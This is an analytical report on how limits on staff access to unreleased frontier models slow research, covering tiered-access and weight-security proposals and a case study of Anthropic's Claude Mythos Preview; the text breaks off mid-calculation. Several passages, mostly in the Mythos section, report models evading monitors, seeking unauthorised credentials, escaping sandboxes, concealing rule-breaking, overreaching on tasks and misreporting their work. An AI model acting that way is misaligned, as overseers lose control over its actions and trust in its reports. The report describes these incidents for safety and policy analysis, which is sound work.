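# Research-speed costs of restricting researchers' access to unreleased frontier models

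## What access to an unreleased model means, and how limiting it costs time

AI companies normally use their strongest models internally before any customer can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained and can use but has not offered to the public. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and GPT models, tightened the conditions under which their own employees and computing jobs may access such models. These limits guard against serious harms but also take up researchers' time, and no published study has measured how much.

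Developers may keep a model in-house for weeks because they are still testing and changing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. The only known figure for GPT-5 is that METR, an outside evaluator, had access to it for three weeks, and OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. The model also changes during this period. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites Anthropic's account that its staff used several successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still being trained.

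Companies may also keep a model internal permanently. Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to do so, since a model that automates research gives its owner a lead that a public release would hand to competitors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports a debate over keeping future models internal permanently because of the danger they might pose. Researchers excluded from a model six weeks before its release wait six weeks, but if the model is never released, their exclusion has no end date.

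### Kinds of access

"Access" covers at least seven permissions, and a rule that removes one can leave the others untouched.

The most common kind of access is using the model as an assistant, which answers questions, or as an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. Even this kind of access varies a good deal. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an agent inside a company may read proprietary code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

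A reduced-safeguard version of a model has its refusals or filters removed. Evaluators want it because when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model through additional training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that required fine-tuning and could not have been run through a chat window. Researchers took 80 of the company's real reinforcement learning environments (tasks in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) where models had cheated or could have cheated, and deliberately trained a model on them. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems.

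Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its output by reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An API, the interface through which outside programs send requests and receive answers, does not normally expose activations. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it does not normally expose the model's parameters either. Some interpretability research needs direct access to parameters, as does some alignment research, which works on making models behave as intended and detecting when they do not. The parameters include the weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. However, researchers can read activations without having the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) mentions the National Deep Inference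 Fabric, a public service in the United States through which researchers inspect the internal states of openly published models. A developer could in principle run a similar service for its own staff.

The remaining two permissions give access to information. One is to read transcripts, which record what a model received, wrote and did, and which a person can study without being able to run the model. The other is to know how the model was built, including its data, code, rewards and known defects. For instance, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This may teach the model to hide that reasoning. An evaluator who relies on the chain of thought needs to know this happened, and may not discover it by testing.

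Developers do not publish which permissions each job comes with, so the needs in the table are inferences from what each job involves. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Evaluators test a model's capabilities and behaviour, usually before release.

| Kind of access | Software engineer | Pretraining researcher | Interpretability researcher | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant or agent | Daily | Daily | Daily | Daily, also as the object of tests |
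| Reduced-safeguard version | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Fine-tuning | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Activations | No | Sometimes | Constantly | Sometimes |
| Weights | No | Through the training system | Directly, or through a tool that serves activations | Rarely |
| Transcripts | Own sessions | Sometimes | Often | Constantly |
| How the model was built | Little | In detail, for their own part | In part | In part |

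### Why developers limit access

Delaney and colleagues sort the risks of internal use by who causes the harm. An employee or contractor may steal the weights, tamper with the next model's training, or use the current one for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Models may also take harmful actions on their own initiative. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had already gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The standard remedy is least privilege, the security rule that each person gets only the access their task requires. Developers can apply it through access tiers, which state who may use a model, in which form and for what work. They can also replace standing access, which a person holds all the time, with permission for a single task.

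### Five ways in which limits cost time

*Waiting for approval.* OpenAI halted part of its research computing after agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says staff then reviewed each workload (one computing job, such as a training run, an evaluation or an agent session) to decide whether it could safely resume. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. The time lost depends on how many jobs one approval covers and on what the researcher does while waiting, so a two-day wait may delay the research by two days or by only an hour.

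Researchers who must work with a weaker model lose output for as long as they are excluded from the stronger one, and they lose more when the gap between the models is larger. The loss can be calculated from uplift, which is how many times as much a person produces with an AI model as without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher's uplift is 2 with the unreleased model and 1.5 with the released one. Exclusion then reduces that researcher's output by 1 − 1.5/2, or a quarter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that leading companies hold more capable systems than the public can use, but a gap in capability does not translate directly into a gap in output. In the *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), physicists estimate that openly published models are six months to a year behind the commercial frontier, and they expect theorists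 who must rely on them to be at a disadvantage. However, they are comparing a different pair of models, and they do not measure how much work is lost.

Compartmentalisation, or keeping knowledge of a project from colleagues who do not work on it, can lead one team to repeat another's failed experiment or to puzzle over a behaviour that another team has already explained. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Staff connected the habit to other training tasks whose instructions did include a reviewer, and rolled back three days of training. A colleague who saw only the model's output would not have known what caused the habit.

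Moving to a secured environment can require researchers to rebuild their tools. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. A researcher whose scripts download a software library or call one of those services has to rewrite them before the experiment will run again. Most of this delay comes once, during the move, whereas approvals cause repeated delays. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure and was referring to its whole programme of security work.

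Some projects are *never started*, and no log records them, because people who expect a refusal often do not ask. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers learn what their systems can do largely by using them. If so, an engineer who cannot try the new model may never find out that an idea shelved last year has become feasible. This may be the largest of the five losses, but it is also the easiest to exaggerate, since anyone can name a project they would have done with access.

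Lost staff hours do not necessarily mean lost research. Where experiments already queue for chips, the wait for approval may overlap with the wait for hardware and add no further delay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that how far computing power holds back frontier research is "not publicly established".

### Wide access or narrow access

One argument for wide access is that it speeds both capability research and safety research. Many users doing ordinary work run into faults that no test designer thought of, and they learn sooner what the model is good for. Formal testing does miss things. Anthropic conceded in September 2026 that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. Those incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations run outside the company, however, so they do not show that wider staff use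 would have caught the problem. Another argument is that safety teams will need the best model for their own work. Stix and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's expectation that AI will eventually perform "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". A safety team without the best model would then fall behind the systems it is supposed to check. Restricting access to selected teams also weakens oversight, because fewer people can see what the model does and what its users do with it.

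The opposing position is that most work needs only a narrow kind of access. An engineer who wants working code, for example, has no use for the weights. Outside customers already do a great deal through interfaces that Kwon and Casper describe as tiered, metered and logged. Even some of the most sensitive testing can be done with narrow access. Anthropic now asks cyber evaluators to work by default in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is the model's API, with separate arrangements for tests that need the internet. At OpenAI, some research resumed soon after the July incident under a more limited way of running code, though other workloads needed further changes before they could resume.

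*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* finds closed models generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. It considers commercial products used by outside scientists, who have little information about what lies behind them. A developer can give an employee that information without giving it to the whole company. The paper's argument is therefore a reason not to give researchers shallow access, but a much weaker reason not to limit access to a few people.

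In practice, the two positions divide over whether people can say in advance what they will need. Someone repairing a data pipeline usually can, but this is harder for an alignment researcher who follows a strange behaviour from a transcript into the activations and then into the training data. Under least privilege, each of those steps may require a new request. Narrow access could therefore suit most employees and still burden a few heavily, plausibly including alignment and evaluation staff.

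### Pauses, overheads and reassignments

Access limits usually come with other measures that also slow research. An access limit restricts which people or jobs may use a model, and in what form, while the model stays available to others. A training pause stops work on the model itself, even for people with every permission. Monitoring uses chips that could have run experiments. A reassignment moves staff to other work.

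Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 describes three different measures. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Press accounts grouped these measures together. Fortune (2026) mentioned the reassigned engineers and the tightened access in one sentence, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the reassignment alongside the pauses.

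OpenAI's post of 18 August is similarly mixed. It reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, a reduction in standing privileges, and a monitoring overhead of roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute (the computation used to run the models). This does not mean that research slowed by a fifth. Fortune's (2026) report on the pause set OpenAI's "great cost" beside outside experts' estimate that investigating the Hugging Face attack had used $4 million to $15 million of computing, which is a separate expense.

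Most of these cases can be separated by asking what would change if every employee and every job received full permission tomorrow. The queue for approvals would disappear, but a training pause would continue, the monitors would still use chips, and the 150 engineers would still be working on security. The workloads that OpenAI held until staff had moved them to secured environments are harder to classify. OpenAI calls them paused, but many could presumably have run immediately in the old environment if the company had allowed it, so the delay was a limit on the jobs' access, whatever permissions the researchers had.

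## Proposals for tiered access, and the teams they would slow

Published proposals for limiting access inside AI companies differ in what they limit. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written by Stix and colleagues for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes tiers that govern any use of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, deals mainly with who may access the weights. Apollo's tiers could considerably slow an engineer who only wants help with code, while RAND's levels would barely affect that engineer. An interpretability researcher with full permission under both could still work more slowly.

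### Apollo's internal usage policy

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended that each company write an internal usage policy stating which employees may use a given internal model, for what work and under which conditions. The policy would also cover AI systems that use other AI systems. Employees would get access on a need-to-know basis, with at least two tiers. Selected staff with security clearance, such as security research teams, would get full access. Other staff, such as product and sales teams, would get limited access or none.

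Permissions would narrow as models become more capable. The company would reassess needs before each new model went into internal use, so a team with full use of one model might get only certain features of the next.

Two new bodies would run the system. An internal deployment team of technical and governance staff would test the model, apply the restrictions and report to an oversight board. The board would decide whether the company may use the model internally, then write the usage policy. Stix and colleagues see an advantage in filling the board with independent outsiders. For models that affect national security, it could consist of government officials, who might require staff to obtain clearances and pass background checks.

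The order of these steps affects research speed because testing comes before the tiers exist. The testers have the model while everyone else waits for their results and the board's decision. Alignment researchers outside the internal deployment team wait along with the sales staff. Stix and colleagues want the testers to have the model's chain of thought, fine-tuning access, scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent) and enough time. For other users, they suggest controls such as usage limits and expiring access tokens, and they want no employee to be able to run large fine-tuning jobs unmonitored.

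### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a company could expect to keep away from the weights. Each level includes every measure required at the levels below it. RAND offers these measures as benchmarks for security teams to adapt.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff who may reach the weights | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant subgroups of employees | Little beyond logging |
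| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | The full relevant development team | A hardware key for sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the form of access | No direct copying, permissions that lapse, security reviews |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | As at level 3, with stricter vetting | At least 24 hours before a change to the interface code can go through |
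| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As at level 4, but nobody works alone | An isolated network, with most work done in person |

The largest change for researchers comes at level 3, where the company starts to guard against its own employees. At level 2, a researcher may still copy the weights to a separate server to use them. At level 3, even authorised staff must use a restricted route. One is a service, checked by the security team, that returns only text or performs a fixed set of fine-tuning operations. Up to 100 people may run any code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Only 20 may make copies. Nobody keeps permission indefinitely, and two people must approve changes to sensitive code. Security staff must also review sensitive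 actions in advance, which RAND concedes "may introduce a significant delay".

These caps do not apply to people who only send the model text and read its replies, since RAND assumes that even the public can do that. They therefore do not slow most engineers, but they do affect people who train models or study their internals. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research breaks the level 3 rules because it gives its user the full weights. Someone would have to rewrite these tools or move them to the isolated network.

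RAND suggests that an approved researcher might be allowed to take out 1 gigabyte of data a month. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 layers and that a researcher records 10,000 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes each. One token then produces 2 megabytes, so the monthly quota covers 500 tokens, or less than a page of text. The researcher could not take raw activations away for study, but could still analyse millions of tokens inside the environment and bring out only charts and summary statistics, provided that their tools worked there. Most of the delay would then come from moving the tools, and it would recur whenever a new idea needed a new tool.

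At security level 4, RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail its strict software review because they depend on so much outside code, and says that securing or replacing them would take very significant effort. The security team can also veto decisions about networks, products and the working environment. At level 5, RAND expects some interpretability research to take place on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave each month. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5.

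### What the experts said about the cost

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 22 of whom worked in information security or on insider threats. The report describes the experts' disagreements about lost productivity but does not measure the loss. They disagreed most sharply about measures at security levels 4 and 5 that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to around the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

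RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict, because people who have a safe way to do their work don't need the weights. This is convincing for routine fine-tuning, where the operations are known in advance, but less so for exploratory interpretability work, because RAND falls back on the isolated network for people who need the most flexibility. It says this option costs more and is harder to extend to many users.

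*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from RAND, looks at protecting know-how, such as a new training technique, instead of weights. It expects the conflict with productivity to be worse here, because know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. In its scheme, which also has five levels, staff start to notice constraints at level 3. At level 4, a company would ban AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule the study calls "particularly challenging" for AI research because researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

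The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures are burdensome but necessary against the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden for a particular organisation, and few would accept that burden in their own work. The study lists 20 workshop participants, including one with expertise in AI research and one with expertise in AI safety. Ten of the 20 took part remotely and in their own time. The experts' judgement that the burden is heavy is credible, since security specialists have little reason to exaggerate it, but the study is a poor guide to which researchers would bear it.

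Later work on level 5 treats lost productivity as a design problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for data-centre standards that are "productivity-optimised" and specific to each use. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology writes that reaching level 5 while staying productive and competitive would take "unprecedented coordination" among AI companies, data-centre operators and governments. Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* a national programme to make level 5 available in case it becomes strategically important. The programme would postpone much of the slowdown in daily research, because a country can prepare for level 5 without yet applying it to researchers.

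### Why alignment and evaluation teams might lose most

In a fine-grained system, each kind of access needs its own permission. How much the system slows a person therefore depends on how many kinds they need and how often those needs change. By this measure, alignment and evaluation teams seem likely to lose a lot of time.

Evaluators routinely send messages that resemble the misuse these controls are meant to stop. At level 3, RAND wants companies to detect and block questions about dangerous content and attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, and to suspend the account in severe cases. For sufficiently capable models, it also wants no separate interface that would let anyone avoid the monitoring. An evaluation team would need a formal exception, perhaps a version of the model with reduced safeguards, whose monitors record dangerous requests without blocking them.

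Rate limits could have a similar effect. RAND mentions a cap of 100 tokens per second for each set of credentials, because at that speed a thief would probably need months to extract the weights. An evaluation of 10,000 conversations with 5,000 tokens each produces 50 million tokens, which would take nearly six days on one set of credentials under that cap. A software engineer reading the model's answers one at a time might never reach the limit.

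Alignment researchers also change projects often, and each change can require new permissions. A researcher who moves from studying hidden reasoning to studying reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored) may need different training environments and transcripts, and a different version of the model.

Delays are worse for evaluators when the release date is fixed, because each day they spend waiting for access is lost from testing, and some tests never get run. In a three-week testing period (15 working days), a four-day wait would use up more than a quarter of the time.

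The teams that build models could object that they also need unusual access and have deadlines. Pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers routinely change the weights. But they tend to work through the same training system for months, so one set of permissions lasts them longer. They can also try many ideas on small models, and RAND's benchmarks for research mainly cover work on large trained ones. Alignment researchers use small models too, but these don't help when they want to know how the newest model behaves. Interpretability and evaluation staff therefore plausibly lose more time than pretraining staff, although a pretraining team that redesigns its training system every few weeks would face much the same problem.

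### The reply that need would put them in the top tier

If companies set access tiers by need, the people who check a model should be among the first to get it. Stix and colleagues give an example in which security research teams receive full access while product and sales receive little, and their procedure gives testers the model first. Safety staff could even gain from such a system, because they would get the model earlier and compete with fewer colleagues for the chips that run it.

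The reply is a good answer to the fear that safety teams would be shut out altogether, but difficulties remain. "Security research" does not obviously include alignment research, so the board would have to decide whether someone who studies a model's hidden reasoning qualifies. Full access also depends on clearance, so new recruits start outside the top tier even if their work requires it. Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues wrote their report, argued separately in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to models' internals, which suggests that even top-tier access can be too limited.

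Headcount caps can also exclude researchers who need access. RAND allows 50 people on the isolated network, so a 30-person interpretability team would leave 20 places for everyone else who needs direct access. If the company chose a cap in the low tens, some of the team would be shut out. Apollo's tiers admit fewer people as capability grows, so places would be scarcest for the models that alignment researchers most want to examine.

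The most serious weakness is that the top tier also has the most rules. Researchers with direct access to the weights routinely deal with RAND's two-person approvals, security reviews and isolated rooms, which people who only exchange text with a model never face. At level 5, they would also need a trusted colleague present throughout. Top-tier membership allows a researcher to run an experiment, but how long it takes depends on these rules. Membership may not help at all where a company approves jobs rather than people, as OpenAI did after the July 2026 attack.

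Even so, alignment teams would not necessarily lose more than other teams. Under Apollo's tiers, a product engineer may lose all access to the model, which reduced a person's output by a quarter in the earlier uplift example. Under RAND's levels, the same engineer keeps using the model and loses nothing. The claim that safety teams lose the most is therefore stronger for rules about weights and internals than for rules about who may use the model.

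### An illustrative calculation of approval waits

This example uses invented figures to show which features of an approval system matter. An interpretability study needs 20 working days of research and four approvals, for instance for activations, a model version with reduced safeguards, fine-tuning and a set of training records. Each approval takes two days on average, and the researcher can't make progress on the study while waiting.

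If the researcher asks for one approval at a time, the waits add up to 4 × 2 = 8 days. The study takes 28 days instead of 20, which is 40% longer. Over a year, the researcher completes about 29% fewer studies, because the researcher spends 8 of every 28 days waiting.

Asking for all four at the start is faster, but the study still can't begin until the slowest approval arrives. Suppose that the waits are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most waits are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. With four requests pending, the first approval arrives after 2/4 of a day on average. The next takes another 2/3 of a day, the third another 2/2, and the last another 2/1. The expected total is

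2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 4.2 days,

or 21% of the original 20. The terms can be added in this way because, under an exponential distribution, a request that has already waited a day is no closer to approval than a new one.

This estimate assumes independent decisions on the four requests. If one reviewer decides them all in a single sitting, the average delay falls to two days, or 10%. The estimate also assumes that the researcher knows at the start what the study will need. In exploratory work, the researcher may learn that fine-tuning is necessary only after studying the activations, and the delay then moves back towards 40%. A researcher with a second project can work on it during some of the wait, which saves working days but does not make the first study finish sooner.

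An engineer who needs one approval a year, by contrast, waits two days out of about 220 working days and loses about 1% of them. Both people wait the same average time per request, so the difference comes entirely from how often they have to ask.

A company could reduce the difference with bundles, sets of permissions that it approves in advance for a role. Anyone joining the interpretability team would receive its usual permissions together and renew them once a year. The table assumes the researcher does 11 studies a year and requests any remaining approvals at the same time.

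| Arrangement | Average delay per study | Increase over 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Four approvals, one after another | 8 days | 40% |
| Four approvals, requested together | 4.2 days | 21% |
| Bundle covers two of the four | 3 days | 15% |
| Bundle covers three of the four | 2 days | 10% |
| Bundle covers all four, with one two-day renewal a year | 0.2 days | 1% |

With a complete bundle, the researcher loses no more time than the engineer. A single missing permission still causes a 10% delay, so the bundle has to match the work closely. The company also has to approve it for the role rather than for each project. If a committee had to approve a bundle for every new study and took five days on average, the delay would be 25%, which is longer than for four separate requests made together.

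Bundles weaken security because they bring back much of the standing access that tiers were meant to remove. A dishonest employee, or someone who has stolen that employee's account, could use every permission in the bundle, including those that the current study does not need. A compromise is to approve the person in advance but activate each permission only on request, for a few hours, through an automatic check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this just-in-time privileged access at their third level, and it fits the expiring tokens that Stix and colleagues suggest. The researcher would wait minutes instead of days, and the company would have a record of each use. The reviews that RAND wants before particular sensitive actions would still apply, so a study that depended on many such actions would remain slow even with a complete bundle.

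## Claude Mythos Preview: what early staff use was worth at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic kept an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from most of its staff for 24 hours. It later published an estimate of how much the model sped up the company's work, which can be used to estimate roughly how much withholding such a model slows research.

Mythos Preview was a bigger improvement on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than Anthropic's new models usually are. It was especially good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, says the company therefore decided against a general release. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's own staff had been using the model for six weeks when the card was published.

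### The 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Claude Mythos Preview's training results were strong enough that the company worried the model, if misaligned, might act against it from inside its systems. For 24 hours Anthropic allowed only a small testing group to use the model, and it kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent.

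Alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, a second model acted out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour from Claude Mythos Preview. The team repeated this test while suppressing the internal signals that appear when Mythos Preview detects a possible test. Other assessments looked at whether Mythos Preview could evade monitoring, hide its abilities or reason through a problem without writing anything down. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights and cryptographic keys. Perhaps the most realistic assessment replayed a week of prompts that employees had sent to coding agents.

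The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and on hard mathematics it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead with wider staff use, which began on 24 February after research leaders reviewed the recommendation.

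The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. Its direct effect on research speed was small, because most staff went without the new model for a day and presumably kept using Opus 4.6.

Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside real agent tools. It is unclear whether later models got a longer review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes monitored pilot use by staff. Its table of contents lists no section on a review before that use, but Anthropic may still have done one. Anthropic now has a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intends only for internal use, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post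 on the company's August 2026 risk assessment. Staff excluded from using that model would therefore have no release to wait for.

### What the review missed

Anthropic admits that the review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Early versions sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. They searched for credentials nobody had given them, reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately closed off and, in rare cases, tried to conceal that they had broken a rule. One version put internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked another version to stop a single evaluation, it also stopped similar evaluations belonging to other users, so staff use of the model wasted some research time as well as saving it.

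Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions, and adjusted the model's training several times in response. It did not see equally severe behaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

The company's retrospective gives several reasons why the review missed this. The automated tests could not convincingly imitate the very long working sessions that worried Anthropic most. The team had not rehearsed on an earlier version, and having only one day encouraged it to look for blatant failures. The access limit also contributed, because a small group could not produce the variety of situations that later arose across the company.

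The behaviour was even harder to find because it was rare. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs. The chance of not seeing an event of probability p in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so testers would need at least 3 million transcripts for the same chance.

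Anthropic's standard automated audit runs 2,300 sessions per model. Because these sessions are designed to provoke misbehaviour, they should reveal some kinds of it much faster than ordinary use would. They are less useful for detecting behaviour that appears mainly in long, ordinary work.

### Is this a case for wide access?

These incidents are good evidence that many people doing ordinary work will find faults that testers miss. Staff used the model heavily and for varied tasks, and Anthropic changed the model's training because of what this use revealed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes use of the model across research and development, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without frequent human involvement. By contrast, small-scale pilot use by outside partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents.

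That contrast suggests scale matters, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Anthropic used an automated system to read its own staff's transcripts, but for the partners it mentions only what they reported. The partners may also have used different versions of the model for a narrower range of work.

Some of the behaviour was also discovered without wide staff use. In one of the most serious incidents, during a test with a simulated user, an early version broke out of a closed test computer as instructed, then published details of its method without being asked. Monitoring during training had also found loosely similar behaviour, including attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. Anthropic said it was unclear how behaviour seen in training would carry over to real use. A better understanding of training records might have given the company some of the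 same warning before any employee used the model.

Wide use also exposed Anthropic to the same behaviour that it helped the company discover. Anthropic admits that when it first gave staff the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. In the risk update, it judges the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also reports errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and says that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Learning from a few dozen incidents was acceptable because none of them did lasting damage, but incidents with a stronger model might.

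The case therefore supports letting safety researchers study large amounts of monitored, realistic use. It is weaker evidence about how many employees need access. A smaller group could use the model for longer, which is close to what OpenAI later arranged for one of its own models. But a tenth as many people using the model at the same rate would need ten times as long to produce the same number of transcripts, and their work would probably be less varied. Safety staff would also need permission to read the transcripts, whoever produced them.

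### What staff said the model was worth

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. A geometric mean suits ratios and gives less weight to a few very high answers than an ordinary average does. For answers of 2x and 8x, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, 4x, while the ordinary average is 5x.

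The wide spread matters for access limits because a company loses more by excluding someone with an uplift of 8 than someone with an uplift of 2. Anthropic does not break the answers down by team, so readers cannot tell whether alignment researchers gained more or less than others. It also does not give the number of respondents. In a separate survey on the model's strengths and weaknesses, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

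Mythos Preview sped up individual tasks more than it sped up Anthropic's research as a whole. Anthropic estimates that the model less than doubled the overall pace of progress, and that doubling it through faster individual tasks would take roughly ten times the uplift staff reported.

Much of the difference comes from computing power, since researchers have to test promising ideas in large training runs, which an assistant does not speed up. Suppose an experiment takes ten days to prepare and ten days to run. An uplift of 4 cuts the preparation to two and a half days, so the whole experiment takes 12.5 days instead of 20, which is 1.6 times as fast. Even if preparation took no time, the work would only be twice as fast. Researchers can prepare other experiments while they wait, but if everyone does so, more experiments will compete for the same chips.

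Extra effort also tends to bring diminishing returns. Anthropic expects that doubling its headcount would fall far short of doubling its rate of progress.

### Why the early claims shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions independently. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, credit was harder to assign once the company knew the full timeline. Anthropic notes that it focused on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had credited to the model.

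In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the model to make a program run faster. At the end of this work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as a new best. A colleague who saw only the best time would have overestimated the improvement.

Checking a model's work takes time, which reduces the uplift. From 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5, Anthropic collected 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. Anthropic also says that AI sped up its engineering more than its research judgement, and that the total effect was well short of doubling the pace of progress.

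### How much weight the figures can bear

The estimate of fourfold uplift is weak evidence. Anthropic has not published the question's wording or the full distribution of answers. Respondents had to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, and few of them are likely to have worked that way recently. People also often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

Anthropic also has a reason to prefer a high figure for productivity, because it sells AI models and benefits when people believe the models make workers more productive. Its safety policy, however, sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one, which gives the company a reason to prefer a lower figure for progress. There is no sign that Anthropic adjusted either figure, but outsiders cannot check them.

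METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It recommends that Anthropic change how it frames its internal surveys, question more people, offer finer response options, and report other kinds of evidence. This advice is also relevant to the Mythos Preview productivity survey, which METR was not reviewing, given the lack of published detail about that survey.

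METR also tested Mythos 5 before its release. In a report that Anthropic quotes, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This gives some outside support for the view that the model could not replace researchers, but it does not verify how much faster the model made them.

The estimates may also soon be out of date. SiliconANGLE reports that in August 2026 Anthropic still believed AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress, but was less confident of this than before.

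### What withholding the model would cost

Anthropic has not published an estimate of what it would lose by keeping Mythos Preview from its staff. The calculation below combines Anthropic's figures with an assumption about the previous model.

Staff who could not use Mythos Preview would still have Opus 4.6, so comparing the new model with no AI would exaggerate the loss. If Opus 4.6 gave them an uplift of 2.5, their output on tasks would fall from 4 to 2.5 without Mythos Preview, a drop of 37.5%.

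To estimate the effect on progress, suppose that progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power e. Economists call e an elasticity. The smaller it is, the less progress responds to extra output from researchers. Anthropic's estimate implies that an uplift of about 40, ten times the reported 4, would double progress:

40ᵉ = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19.

An uplift of 4 then gives 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times the progress possible without AI. This fits Anthropic's statement that the multiplier is below 2. With an uplift of 2.5, progress is 2.5^0.19 ≈ 1.19 times what it would be without AI. Falling back from the new model to the old one therefore costs

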